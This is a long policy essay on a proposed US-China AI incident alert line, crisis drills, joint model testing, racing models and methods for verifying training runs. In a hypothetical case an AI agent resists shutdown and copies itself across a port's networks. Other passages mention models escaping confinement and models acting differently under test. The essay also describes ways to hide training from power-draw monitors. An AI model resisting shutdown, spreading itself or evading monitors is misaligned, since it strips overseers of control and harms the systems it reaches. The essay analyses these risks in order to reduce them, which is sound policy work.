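
Elmgren and Koh would have the State Department run the American end of the line, as it already does for the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models before release under agreements with the leading American companies, would supply the expertise. In Beijing, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian offices because military contacts are usually the first to be disrupted in a dispute.

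The US Treasury and a Chinese vice premier lead the current talks, rather than any of these four offices. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly responsible for model testing, release decisions or talks with rivals about AI risk, and that China has a similar problem. Officials at several agencies could therefore each assume that another had sent the warning. Each side could avoid this by giving one duty officer the authority to send a first message before senior officials meet.

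Civilian offices would be poorly suited to handling an alert about a drone that strayed over a Chinese ship. Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defence channels for such cases, but one of these, the Defense Telephone Link, needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Elmgren and Koh. Bessent has spoken of prompt alerts, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), but the alerts would need a specific deadline. Two hours for a first message, with details to follow, would be demanding but feasible if companies had to report to their own government just as quickly.

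### What the message would contain

A useful first alert would state when the system got out, which kinds of computers it can enter, how to recognise it, whether it is still spreading and which engineer to call. It would not need to include the model itself or describe its training.

Sharing even this much could be dangerous. If an agent breaks in through an unknown software flaw, describing the flaw helps defenders fix it but also gives the other government's hackers a new way into everyone else's systems. Senders could reduce the danger by describing the traces the agent leaves and withholding the method of entry until the software's maker has released a fix.

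Elmgren and Koh want the channel to be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments, so the receiver would have no duty to act. That makes the channel easier to agree on. But Christopher LaRoche warns, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, that without a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. The two governments could at least agree to acknowledge an alert within an hour, pass it to the operators at risk and report what they find.

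A hostile state could also send a false alert. It might attack a port, blame a runaway agent and hope that the victim holds back. Suppose a government finds an American AI system in its port and thinks it is equally likely to have got there by accident or as part of an attack. If 60% of accidents and 50% of attacks came with an alert, the alert would raise the chance of an accident only from 50% to 55%. Now suppose that every alert must include working instructions for removing the agent. Attackers would rarely send those, because doing so would end their own attack. If 10% of attacks and still 60% of accidents came with such an alert, it would raise the chance of an accident to 86%.

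Impostors are a simpler problem. Criminals or a third state could send a forged alert to make a country shut down its own ports, so the line would need encryption and regular test messages that both sides recognise.

### A hypothetical accident

In this hypothetical case, an American company sells an AI agent that repairs faults in its customers' software. After a bad update, the agent starts to treat attempts to shut it down as faults and copies itself elsewhere to keep working. It reaches ten computers at a Chinese port through a customer's network, and the number of infected machines in China doubles every six hours. The table compares a rehearsed response with an improvised one, counting the hours from the agent's arrival in China.

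| Step | Rehearsed | Improvised | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company notices | Hour 12 | Hour 12 | The agent hides its activity |
| The company tells Washington | Hour 14 | Hour 24 | Lawyers advise waiting |
| Washington alerts Beijing | Hour 16 | Hour 48 | No office has authority to send |
| Beijing accepts the alert as genuine | Hour 17 | Hour 60 | Nobody answers, or officials suspect a trick |
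| The port and other operators cut off the machines | Hour 24 | Hour 72 | The alert stays in a ministry |

By hour 24 the agent is on 160 Chinese computers, and by hour 72 it is on 40,960. Real spread would slow as the agent ran out of vulnerable machines, but the first day would still matter most.

All five steps have to work. If each one works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chain works about 33% of the time. At 95% each, it works about 77% of the time.

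Reporting from companies to their governments is probably the weakest step, because no bilateral agreement can fix it. Each state has to require its own companies to report, and a firm facing lawsuits and a falling share price has reasons to investigate quietly first. According to a Nikkei report cited by Stanciuc, American officials intended to ask AI laboratories on both sides to share information about threats, but a request would not oblige them to do so.

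The fourth step could also fail, because the port's engineers may find the agent before Washington sends anything. They would see an American program copying itself through their network, and Beijing would have to decide whether it was an attack. It would then be useful for Beijing to call Washington and ask. If the company had kept quiet, American officials could honestly deny knowing anything, and Beijing might think they were lying. It would be safer for the officials to say they were checking with the companies than to issue a quick denial.

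Companies may also warn each other faster than governments can. The American firm's engineers could contact the maker of the port's software directly. Similarly, an open Chinese model helped contain the Hugging Face breach without any government alert. But only a government can credibly tell another government that it did not order an attack.

### When governments would stay silent

Governments have an incentive to use the line when the other side is likely to find out anyway, or when both are potential victims.

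| Incident | Reason to speak | Reason for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a model against hospitals | Both countries are targets | A warning may reveal surveillance methods |
| An agent spreads across the border | The rival may suspect an attack | The sender admits losing control |
| An agent escapes inside a laboratory | The rival's models may have the same fault | Nobody abroad would find out |
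| A model goes missing, perhaps to the rival | A criminal thief would threaten both | An accusation reveals how the victim knows |
| A state cyber operation goes wrong | Fear of retaliation | The sender admits the operation |
| Military AI produces a false report | The error could start a clash | The sender reveals a military weakness |

Elmgren and Koh would include theft by third parties on the alert line but exclude incidents clearly ordered by a state. This makes sense, but a victim often can't tell at first whether a state ordered a theft. Suspicion would quickly fall on Beijing. In September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models' outputs on a large scale, probably with their government's knowledge, and China called the charge groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

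Embarrassing AI failures that stay inside one country are the hardest case for an alert line, because the government loses almost nothing by staying silent. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials argued AI talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument gives Beijing another reason to hesitate before reporting a fault in a Chinese model.

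Foreign Policy in Focus notes that neither the wiki episode nor the Hugging Face breach involved a Chinese model or laboratory. An alert line opened in January 2026 might therefore have carried several American admissions and no Chinese ones, and some in Washington would have called that a bad deal. The imbalance may partly reflect what each side can see of its own models' behavior, since many Chinese models are free to download and their makers may never learn what other people's copies have done.

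An error by military AI nearly caused a clash between the US and China in the spring of 2026, according to Huxiu's summary of a CNN report based on four sources. During the war with Iran, an intelligence analyst with US special operations forces used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

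American commanders could not have used an alert line to warn China about this mistake while they still believed the report. A Chinese call asking why American aircraft were approaching the ship might have prompted them to recheck the report. The case supports Lonergan's concern that AI can be destabilising even if neither country lets it control nuclear weapons.

CNN published its report on 18 September, two days before American officials proposed the channel. Huxiu suggests a link, but neither government has confirmed one. Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI.

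### Would anyone call?

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University expects the line to be useful because the two countries need only recognise that they share vulnerabilities, without first trusting each other. Sun told Lim and Kok that named contacts, agreed incident categories and emergency procedures could help them establish facts and each other's intentions early in a crisis. Xiao, also at Tsinghua, would start with emergency contact points at the relevant agencies and build a fuller system on them later.

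Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told the same reporters that the line would be easy to set up but might not be used well. He also noted that private companies were absent and expected little change in the competition. China's record supports his doubt about how the line would be used. Besides the refusals of 2022 and 2023, it left calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline unanswered after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the Hainan collision in 2001, according to Elmgren and Koh.

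Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, argues that this record is a reason to work harder on hotlines. Ruhl's best example is from 2020, when China's military feared a surprise American attack and General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, reportedly reassured his Chinese counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link. That call could ease China's fear, whereas in 1999 and 2001 China had a grievance and expressed it by staying silent. An AI agent loose in a Chinese port would create some fear and some grievance, so Beijing might pass the technical warning to its engineers but refuse to let any minister take a call. The line should therefore let technical staff exchange messages without a political conversation.

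Beijing could also use the line for leverage by demanding concessions for joining it or threatening to leave. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to feel equally threatened by AI accidents. They see some sign of this in China's 2025 national emergency plan, which listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

Washington could also misuse the line to make accusations about copied models. The White House similarly used a cyber line to confront Moscow in 2016. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) therefore proposes limiting the talks to shared technical dangers and leaving out export controls and access to American models.

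### Drills

A government can easily test its line by sending a message without warning and recording who replies. Many contacts in the UN's cyber directory did not answer such tests, so one between Washington and Beijing might well show which offices don't reply before an accident happens. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, likewise urges the two governments to develop a "habit of talking" in advance.

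In a second kind of drill, officials and company engineers from both countries would work through an invented accident together. Crisis Group has suggested joint crisis simulations for US and Chinese defence officials. An AI simulation could start with an incomplete and partly wrong message, because the first real alert will probably be like that. It would reveal which official is afraid to send an alert and which ministry cannot reach a port. Because the accident is invented, the drill would not expose flaws in real models or software, but it would show each government how quickly the other reacts.

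Unlike the ASEAN rescue drills, an AI drill would practise the dangerous event itself. It could show that officials are competent to handle an accident, but not that they would report a real one, because they have no embarrassment to avoid when they know the accident is invented.

Better detection would help more than faster messages if companies notice accidents late. Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology have adapted a method from intelligence work, in which analysts list in advance the signs that would point to a coming loss of control and then watch for them. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) reports that Steven Kelly presented the method in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. If both governments used a common list of signs, an alert could name the ones a company had seen, and the receiver would know what they meant.

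### Testing models together

The Hugging Face breach and the Medicare intrusion both grew out of a company's own testing or training. Better methods for confining models during tests could prevent accidents that an alert line would only report. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment asked how to build sandboxes, or closed environments for running models, that actually contain them. He said exchanges on such problems could improve safety without binding limits on either side, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Such exchanges could also cover models that behave differently when they detect a test.

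Friendly countries have some practice with joint exercises. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which government testing bodies formed in November 2024 with ten founding members, held three by mid-2025. In the first, testers checked the same Meta model's academic knowledge, tendency to invent answers and performance in several languages, partly to learn how their own choices affected the scores. Singapore led the second, which tested two open models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and automated graders did not always agree with human ones. The third covered risks from AI agents, including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, and focused on testing methods rather than on ranking the agents.

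China was not a founding member and took no part in these exercises, although the second included Mandarin and Cantonese. The results show that even friendly institutes have to work to get comparable scores from the same model, so Chinese and American tests of one system could easily disagree for technical reasons. Each government might then accuse the other of bias. A first joint test should therefore probably aim to match methods, not to compare whose models are safer.

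Both sides could test a model that anyone can download, so no company would have to open its systems. Methods for testing dangerous abilities are harder to share, because a method that draws out a model's full skill at cyberattacks would also help an attacker. Tests of how well a model is confined reveal less that an attacker could use, and neither government gains when the other's model escapes.

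Joint testing is difficult even for companies from the same country, and American and Chinese rivals would have more to fear from each other. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 and published the results, but only came close to agreeing on another round in 2026.

### Unofficial talks

Most of the sustained work between the United States and China has happened outside government. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and Brookings have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues' (2026) *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Each side has published project reports, along with three reports on AI terminology. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing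 Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the talks with helping to prepare the official 2024 meeting in Geneva and with progress this year on a common understanding of risks from non-state actors.

The work on terms may prove more useful than the Geneva meeting, since an alert line needs both sides to mean the same thing by "loss of control". Leading Chinese and Western researchers also agreed on some of the substance at a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, where they called for a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval. The agent in the hypothetical case fits that description quite well, but the statement did not bind any company or government.

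Kyle Chan of Brookings told the October event that Beijing's official approval matters because unofficial experts cannot order a company to report or a ministry to answer. He would begin with "selective sharing", in which the two sides discuss a few incidents that are already public. The Hugging Face breach would be a good first subject, because OpenAI has already been embarrassed by it and has little left to hide.

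Xiao adds that American and Chinese researchers now have fewer chances to meet, and recommends meeting online or in third countries, where they need not fear trouble with future travel or their employers. Such a venue could also host the first joint simulation. If it went badly, neither government would have failed in public, and the organisers could give both a list of the steps that didn't work.

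## Could rivals tell each other about AI training and releases without making the race worse?

An alert line deals with accidents that have already begun. Rivals could also inform each other earlier, while they are still building their models, much as the Vienna Document made armies announce exercises weeks ahead. They could give notice of a large training run or a coming release. They could also share the results of tests for dangerous abilities, methods for making models safe, or documents describing how a model behaves. Any of these would make a rival's AI programme easier to understand, but a government may then discover that it is slightly behind and speed up its own work.

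### The menu of 2023

In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on which Cold War measures would suit the large models behind chatbots. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists the measures that resulted. Three years later, companies and friendly governments had adopted much of the list, but the two main rivals had adopted little of it.

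| Proposal of 2023 | Among companies and friendly states by late 2026 | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Existing military lines | An AI incident channel, agreed in September 2026 |
| Incident sharing | Promises of alerts in the Paris Call | The same channel, with no public threshold |
| System cards | OpenAI and Anthropic publish them with their main models | No exchange announced |
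| Watermarks on AI-generated content | Company pledges and an industry standard | No joint standard announced |
| Joint attacks on a model to find its faults | Joint tests by government institutes | None announced |
| Table-top exercises | Proposals from think tanks | None announced |
| Shared datasets and evaluations | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 | Bessent expected an exchange on testing practice |

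System cards are the closest AI equivalent of a military data exchange. They describe a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Outsiders can learn from a card without access to the model, and the card need not include research details that would help a rival copy it. But outsiders have trouble checking what a card says. Shoker and colleagues point out that a card often describes the base model, while the public gets a version with further safety training. A rival state would also have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its models can do.

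A more modest idea from the workshop has attracted less attention. A government could publish its procedures instead of facts about its systems. For example, it could publish the minimum standard a military AI system must meet, or name the official who must approve a worrying capability. This would reveal almost nothing about the technology, and the other side would know whom to ask when something goes wrong.

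### Where American and Chinese documents agree

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in 44 policy and company documents, 30 of them Chinese, collected in April 2024. They found strong overlap on unreliable systems and on telling users what they are dealing with, and moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations, adversarial testing and model registration. Overlap was weak on disclosing information, which any system of notices needs.

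A moderate grade can hide a large difference in what was tested. American developers test whether a model makes it easier to build a biological weapon than an internet search does. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but as a kind of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. The two governments could therefore exchange "chemical risk" results that are barely comparable. A 2024 version of a Chinese standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons, but its drafters later removed the passage.

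Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments discuss how to test for capabilities that threaten national security and how to keep advanced models away from non-state groups. Documents from both countries stress protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Siddiqui and colleagues would send product reliability to international standards bodies and, for now, leave thresholds for computing power and model registration to unofficial talks.

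The American half of this evidence is dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, especially President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. Similar wording also doesn't prove a shared interest. Both countries want to stop the theft of model weights, but Washington suspects China itself of copying American models, so theft by criminals is probably the only kind they can discuss comfortably.

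### A race between two teams

The best-known objection to openness about AI progress comes from a mathematical model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster that affects everyone.

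A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e = 1, the team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, one leads by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5, meaning each team values a safe win by its rival half as much as its own. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the laggard can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. Winning that way is worth nearly 0.4 to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it cuts. The leader has to respond by lowering its own safety to 0.4. The laggard then gains nothing by overtaking, because it would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2, and losing is already worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The race therefore ends with the leader at a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance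 of disaster.

The leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, a lead of 0.5 would have allowed complete safety, while a lead of 0.05 would have meant a 90% chance of disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, it can't react to a close rival. With two teams, each chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1 + e, again up to 1. Strong teams assume they are probably ahead and take care, while weak ones gamble. The formulas in the paper give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

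| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The last two columns matter most, because today's developers test their own models and can't go back to not knowing how capable they are. Openness is dangerous when the teams are close in capability, while secrecy is dangerous when the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. The worse option depends on which situation is more likely. In the second row, there is a 44% chance that the teams are dangerously close and a 25% chance that both are weak enough to gamble, so openness is worse.

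The third row shows the opposite case. Skill matters little there compared with cutting corners, so when teams can't see how far apart they are, almost every team cuts corners, even one that is comfortably ahead. If they can see the gap, the leader can be somewhat more careful.

The model is highly simplified. It assumes that each team chooses its safety level without any chance to bargain, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin.

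### When a small lead decides less

The last of these assumptions matters. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the team with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to, and how much more likely depends on a number called decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 in the score gives a 55% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, about 77% at 6 and 98% at 20.

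In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9, letting rivals see each other's capabilities lowers the risk when decisiveness is below about 6 and raises the risk when decisiveness is higher. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners on safety gains a state little, and a state that sees it is far behind competes less. When decisiveness is high, two states that see they are level have a strong incentive to drop safety precautions, because even a tiny gain could decide the race.

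The paper finds historical cases in which sharing accurate information might have prevented a race and in which it sped one up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union 4. An honest count might have prevented that race. But when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, it publicly proved that a close rival had put up a satellite first, and the United States rushed to launch its own within four months.

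The atomic bomb is the example closest to AI, because decisiveness rose as the research advanced. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and American spending to speed up the work soared. These cases were chosen to illustrate a model, and a missile stockpile differs from a laboratory accident, so the history is suggestive at most.

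Whether governments believe a lead in AI is decisive may matter more than whether it is. A president who believes that "whoever wins AI wins" will treat a lead of a few months as decisive. If Beijing thinks the same way, detailed comparisons of unreleased models are about the worst information the two governments could exchange.

### Warnings that advertise progress

Even a warning purely about safety can reveal that a developer is ahead of its rivals. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders patch their systems. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

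*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability and can warn the public or stay silent. A warning helps defenders protect themselves. A competitor learns from it that the danger is real, which is a reason for care, but also that the laboratory has probably made progress, which is a reason to speed up. Laboratories with the largest leads have the most to lose if competitors speed up, so they stay silent more often. In the paper's numerical example, advanced laboratories report 18% of their dangerous findings and the others 28%, and a public warning makes the competitor speed up 61% of the time.

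The paper then adds a channel for warning defenders that is hidden from the competitor. The share of public warnings that trigger a speed-up falls to 8%, and warnings reduce accident risk by more than six times as much as before. These figures come from invented inputs, and Ding notes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule.

A second result is more encouraging for voluntary measures. If a laboratory gains nothing from a warning except a lower chance of a shared accident, its warnings reduce the total risk even though they provoke rivals to chase it. Being chased harms the laboratory, so it warns only when the added protection outweighs that harm. Outside rewards such as subsidies or good publicity weaken this safeguard. With a large enough reward in the same example, every warning makes the competitor speed up and raises the accident risk.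 Governments that want companies to report hazards should therefore be careful about paying them to do so.

The advice about secrecy is hard for Washington and Beijing to follow, because anything sent over a line between them goes to a competitor. Chinese hospitals use the same software as American ones and need the warning just as much. The two governments could instead send details to the maker of the flawed software, which could issue a fix to customers everywhere without disclosing who found the flaw or which model they used.

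### Seeing a rival slow down

The case for openness is stronger for information about whether a rival is still racing than for information about how good its models are. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce it.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms, each willing to stop at some level of risk if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out only after a delay, the firm that stops first lets its rival race ahead unopposed, and the race can sustain itself indefinitely.

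Learning about a rival's actions faster can also backfire. When firms trust each other only moderately, quicker detection means each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, so early restraint can collapse. It becomes stable again only once detection is very fast.

A companion paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again, and whose internal progress stays hidden until they release a product. The longer progress stays hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival can respond, and the harder it is to sustain a slower pace. This supports the proposal in *The Closing Window* that the United States and China exchange updates on unreleased models. Both papers are about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the two countries.

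The models disagree about openness largely because they assume different preferences. In *Racing to the Precipice*, no team can secure a mutual slowdown, so a team that sees a rival is close learns only how many corners it has to cut to compete. In *Racing to Ruin*, the risk eventually becomes high enough that both firms would rather stop together, and each mainly needs to know that the other will stop too. The first situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma and the second a stag hunt. Rivals should therefore not compare capabilities if they would exploit each other's restraint, but they almost have to if they want to slow down together.

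Some information is fairly safe in either case.

| Information | What the rival learns | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of a specific hazard | How to protect itself, and a hint of the sender's progress | Usually lowers risk |
| Methods for confining a model during tests | How to avoid an escape | Small |
| Notice of a release days ahead | Something it would soon see anyway | Small |
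| Evidence that a run has stopped or stays below a limit | That its own restraint is not one-sided | Lowers risk if both want restraint |
| Notice of a large training run | The rough size and date of the next model | Could go either way |
| Detailed scores of unreleased models | The exact gap between the two | Raises risk if the race is close and decisive |

Rivals can also share less precise information. A government could report only whether a model has passed a danger threshold that both sides test for, rather than the model's score. The other side would learn that it needs stronger safeguards, but not whether it is two weeks or six months behind. The first report that a model had passed the threshold would still be big news, but by then the danger would be real and the other side would need to know.

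### Why a training run is harder to see than an army

Soldiers and tanks usually travel by road or rail, where satellites can count them. But a training run takes place inside a building that looks the same from above whether its chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or standing idle. A company can also pause a run, move it or split it between sites. And because a run doesn't approach a border as troops do, its location gives no clue to its purpose.

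Rivals would also need a threshold for when to notify each other of a training run, and the usual choice is computing power. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations. As a rough illustration, 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second would reach that total in about 12 days. A developer could stay just below the threshold, much as Russia was accused of keeping its exercises under 13,000 troops. And as methods improve, a smaller run can produce an equally capable model.

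Inspection is the most mature way to check a declaration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes visits to data centres and chip factories as deployable now. Inspectors can count chips and read logs, but visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest form of audit, which combines short-notice visits with constant monitoring designed to detect deception, is not yet feasible.

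Locating chips is easier than finding out what they are used for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists on-site inspection as established but invasive, and video walkthroughs as somewhat less established and less invasive. A newer method times how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a signal takes 10 milliseconds or less to go there and back, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This could expose a smuggled chip, but it would not show what the chip is training.

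Researchers are trying to detect AI training from a data centre's power use, without having to trust the chips' owner. In most large training runs, thousands of chips repeatedly compute together and then exchange results, so power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm that needs only two readings a second. On simulated data, it caught at least 96% of the runs that operators made no attempt to hide, with false alarms 1% of the time.

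Only one of eight tested methods for hiding a training run worked, which was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously. It concealed up to 73% of five-minute stretches, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, the method also required roughly two to three and a half times as much computing power for the same result.

The daily test gave false alarms in 0.1% of cases. If two governments used it on 100 data centres every day, they could expect a false alarm about once every ten days. They would need a routine way to ask each other about alarms, or the monitoring would itself lead to accusations.

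Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current supplied to GPUs with a sensor looped around a cable. A monitor trained on the pattern of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. The study used only 23.4 hours of recordings, a tiny sample compared with the activity of a commercial data centre. An operator could also cheat simply by training in secret while inspectors record the "permitted" pattern, because the monitor would then treat training as normal and not flag it later.

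Other tools are further off or cover only part of the problem. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that some proposed monitors need tamper-resistant components that do not yet exist, and treats how tightly outside sensors can limit hidden computing as an open question. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a data centre so that inspectors could compare the traffic with the declared work, but this does not address undeclared data centres.

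Today, a government can confirm a public release by using the model, and can spot most very large data centres from above. It could count the chips inside if the host agreed. But it cannot confirm what a rival has trained in private, or that the rival has trained nothing. It would therefore have to take the sender's word for any notice of a training run sent through the incident channel.

### What governments know about their own companies

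A government has to know what its companies are doing before it can notify a rival. The 2023 workshop raised this problem early, noting that diplomats struggle to give assurances about capabilities they don't know exist inside their own borders. Notifying rivals of military exercises never raised the problem in this form, because a defence ministry orders its own exercises.

Biden's executive order briefly addressed part of this problem in the United States. Besides large training runs, it covered models trained on biological data above a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, and required developers to disclose who held the weights of powerful models and how they protected them. Without that order, American officials depend more on cooperation, including companies' testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

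Chinese law requires companies to register, but the trigger is different. Companies that offer recommendation systems or generative AI able to sway public opinion must file their algorithms and a security assessment with the Cyberspace Administration. Beijing learns a lot from these filings about chatbots with millions of users, but it may learn much less about a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research, which is where a dangerous capability would probably appear first. So the two governments could promise to exchange notices and each find that its own records lack the relevant facts.

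Voluntary company commitments have filled some of the gap. In 2023, leading American developers promised the White House that they would submit to outside security testing, protect their model weights and develop labels for AI-generated content. In 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, joined the company pledges at the Seoul summit, even though the Chinese government did not sign the governments' statement.

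It is hard to show that these promises changed much. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, months before the White House pledges, so some companies were already doing part of what they promised. Chinese firms describe similar work in their own papers. Tencent reports a platform that simulates attacks on its models, and Baichuan tests for bias and alignment. But the 2023 governance paper from Alibaba, another large Chinese developer, treats a neutral outside tester as an option for firms that cannot do the testing themselves, while the American pledges committed companies to outside testing. In both countries, outsiders rely mostly on the companies' own accounts.

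The clearest recent case of restraint, Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos Preview, was one company's choice about one model. In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Other American AI leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk, supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front. Without such tools, executives who agreed on a slower pace would have no dependable way to check whether the others, or their Chinese competitors, were keeping to it.

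### Does safety research leak capability?

Safety methods seem easiest to share. Shoker and colleagues argue that research on making models safer is largely separate from research on making them more powerful, which is why companies already publish some of their safety research while guarding their work on capabilities. They suggest that laboratories exchange sets of dangerous requests that a model should refuse, which would most benefit small developers that cannot afford their own weapons experts.

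Some safety information would also help a rival or a weapon-maker. Training on human feedback made chatbots less likely to give harmful answers, but it also made them better at following instructions, which helped make them successful products. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, could help a rival find faults that hold its own systems back. A good set of test questions about biological weapons is partly a guide to what a weapon-maker needs to find out. American arms-export rules already restrict some of this information, so many laboratories test their models only on material the rules do not cover.

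Even if nothing leaks, sharing safety methods may not reduce the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model of risky technology races, finds that states may respond to safer technology by taking more risks with it. If a new method halves the chance of an accident in each training run, and a government then allows twice as many runs, the total risk stays about the same. *The IAEA Solution*, also from 2022, suggests a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. When the prize for leading is large, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow. It also requires someone to check that the laggard has kept its side, which brings back the problem of seeing inside a data centre.

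During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on preventing accidental nuclear detonations, although each was building weapons to use against the other. Making a warhead safer did not make it more destructive, and an accidental explosion in either country could have started a war. Methods for confining a model during tests are the closest AI equivalent, because they add little to what the model can do. However, a company that has them may test something more dangerous than it otherwise would.
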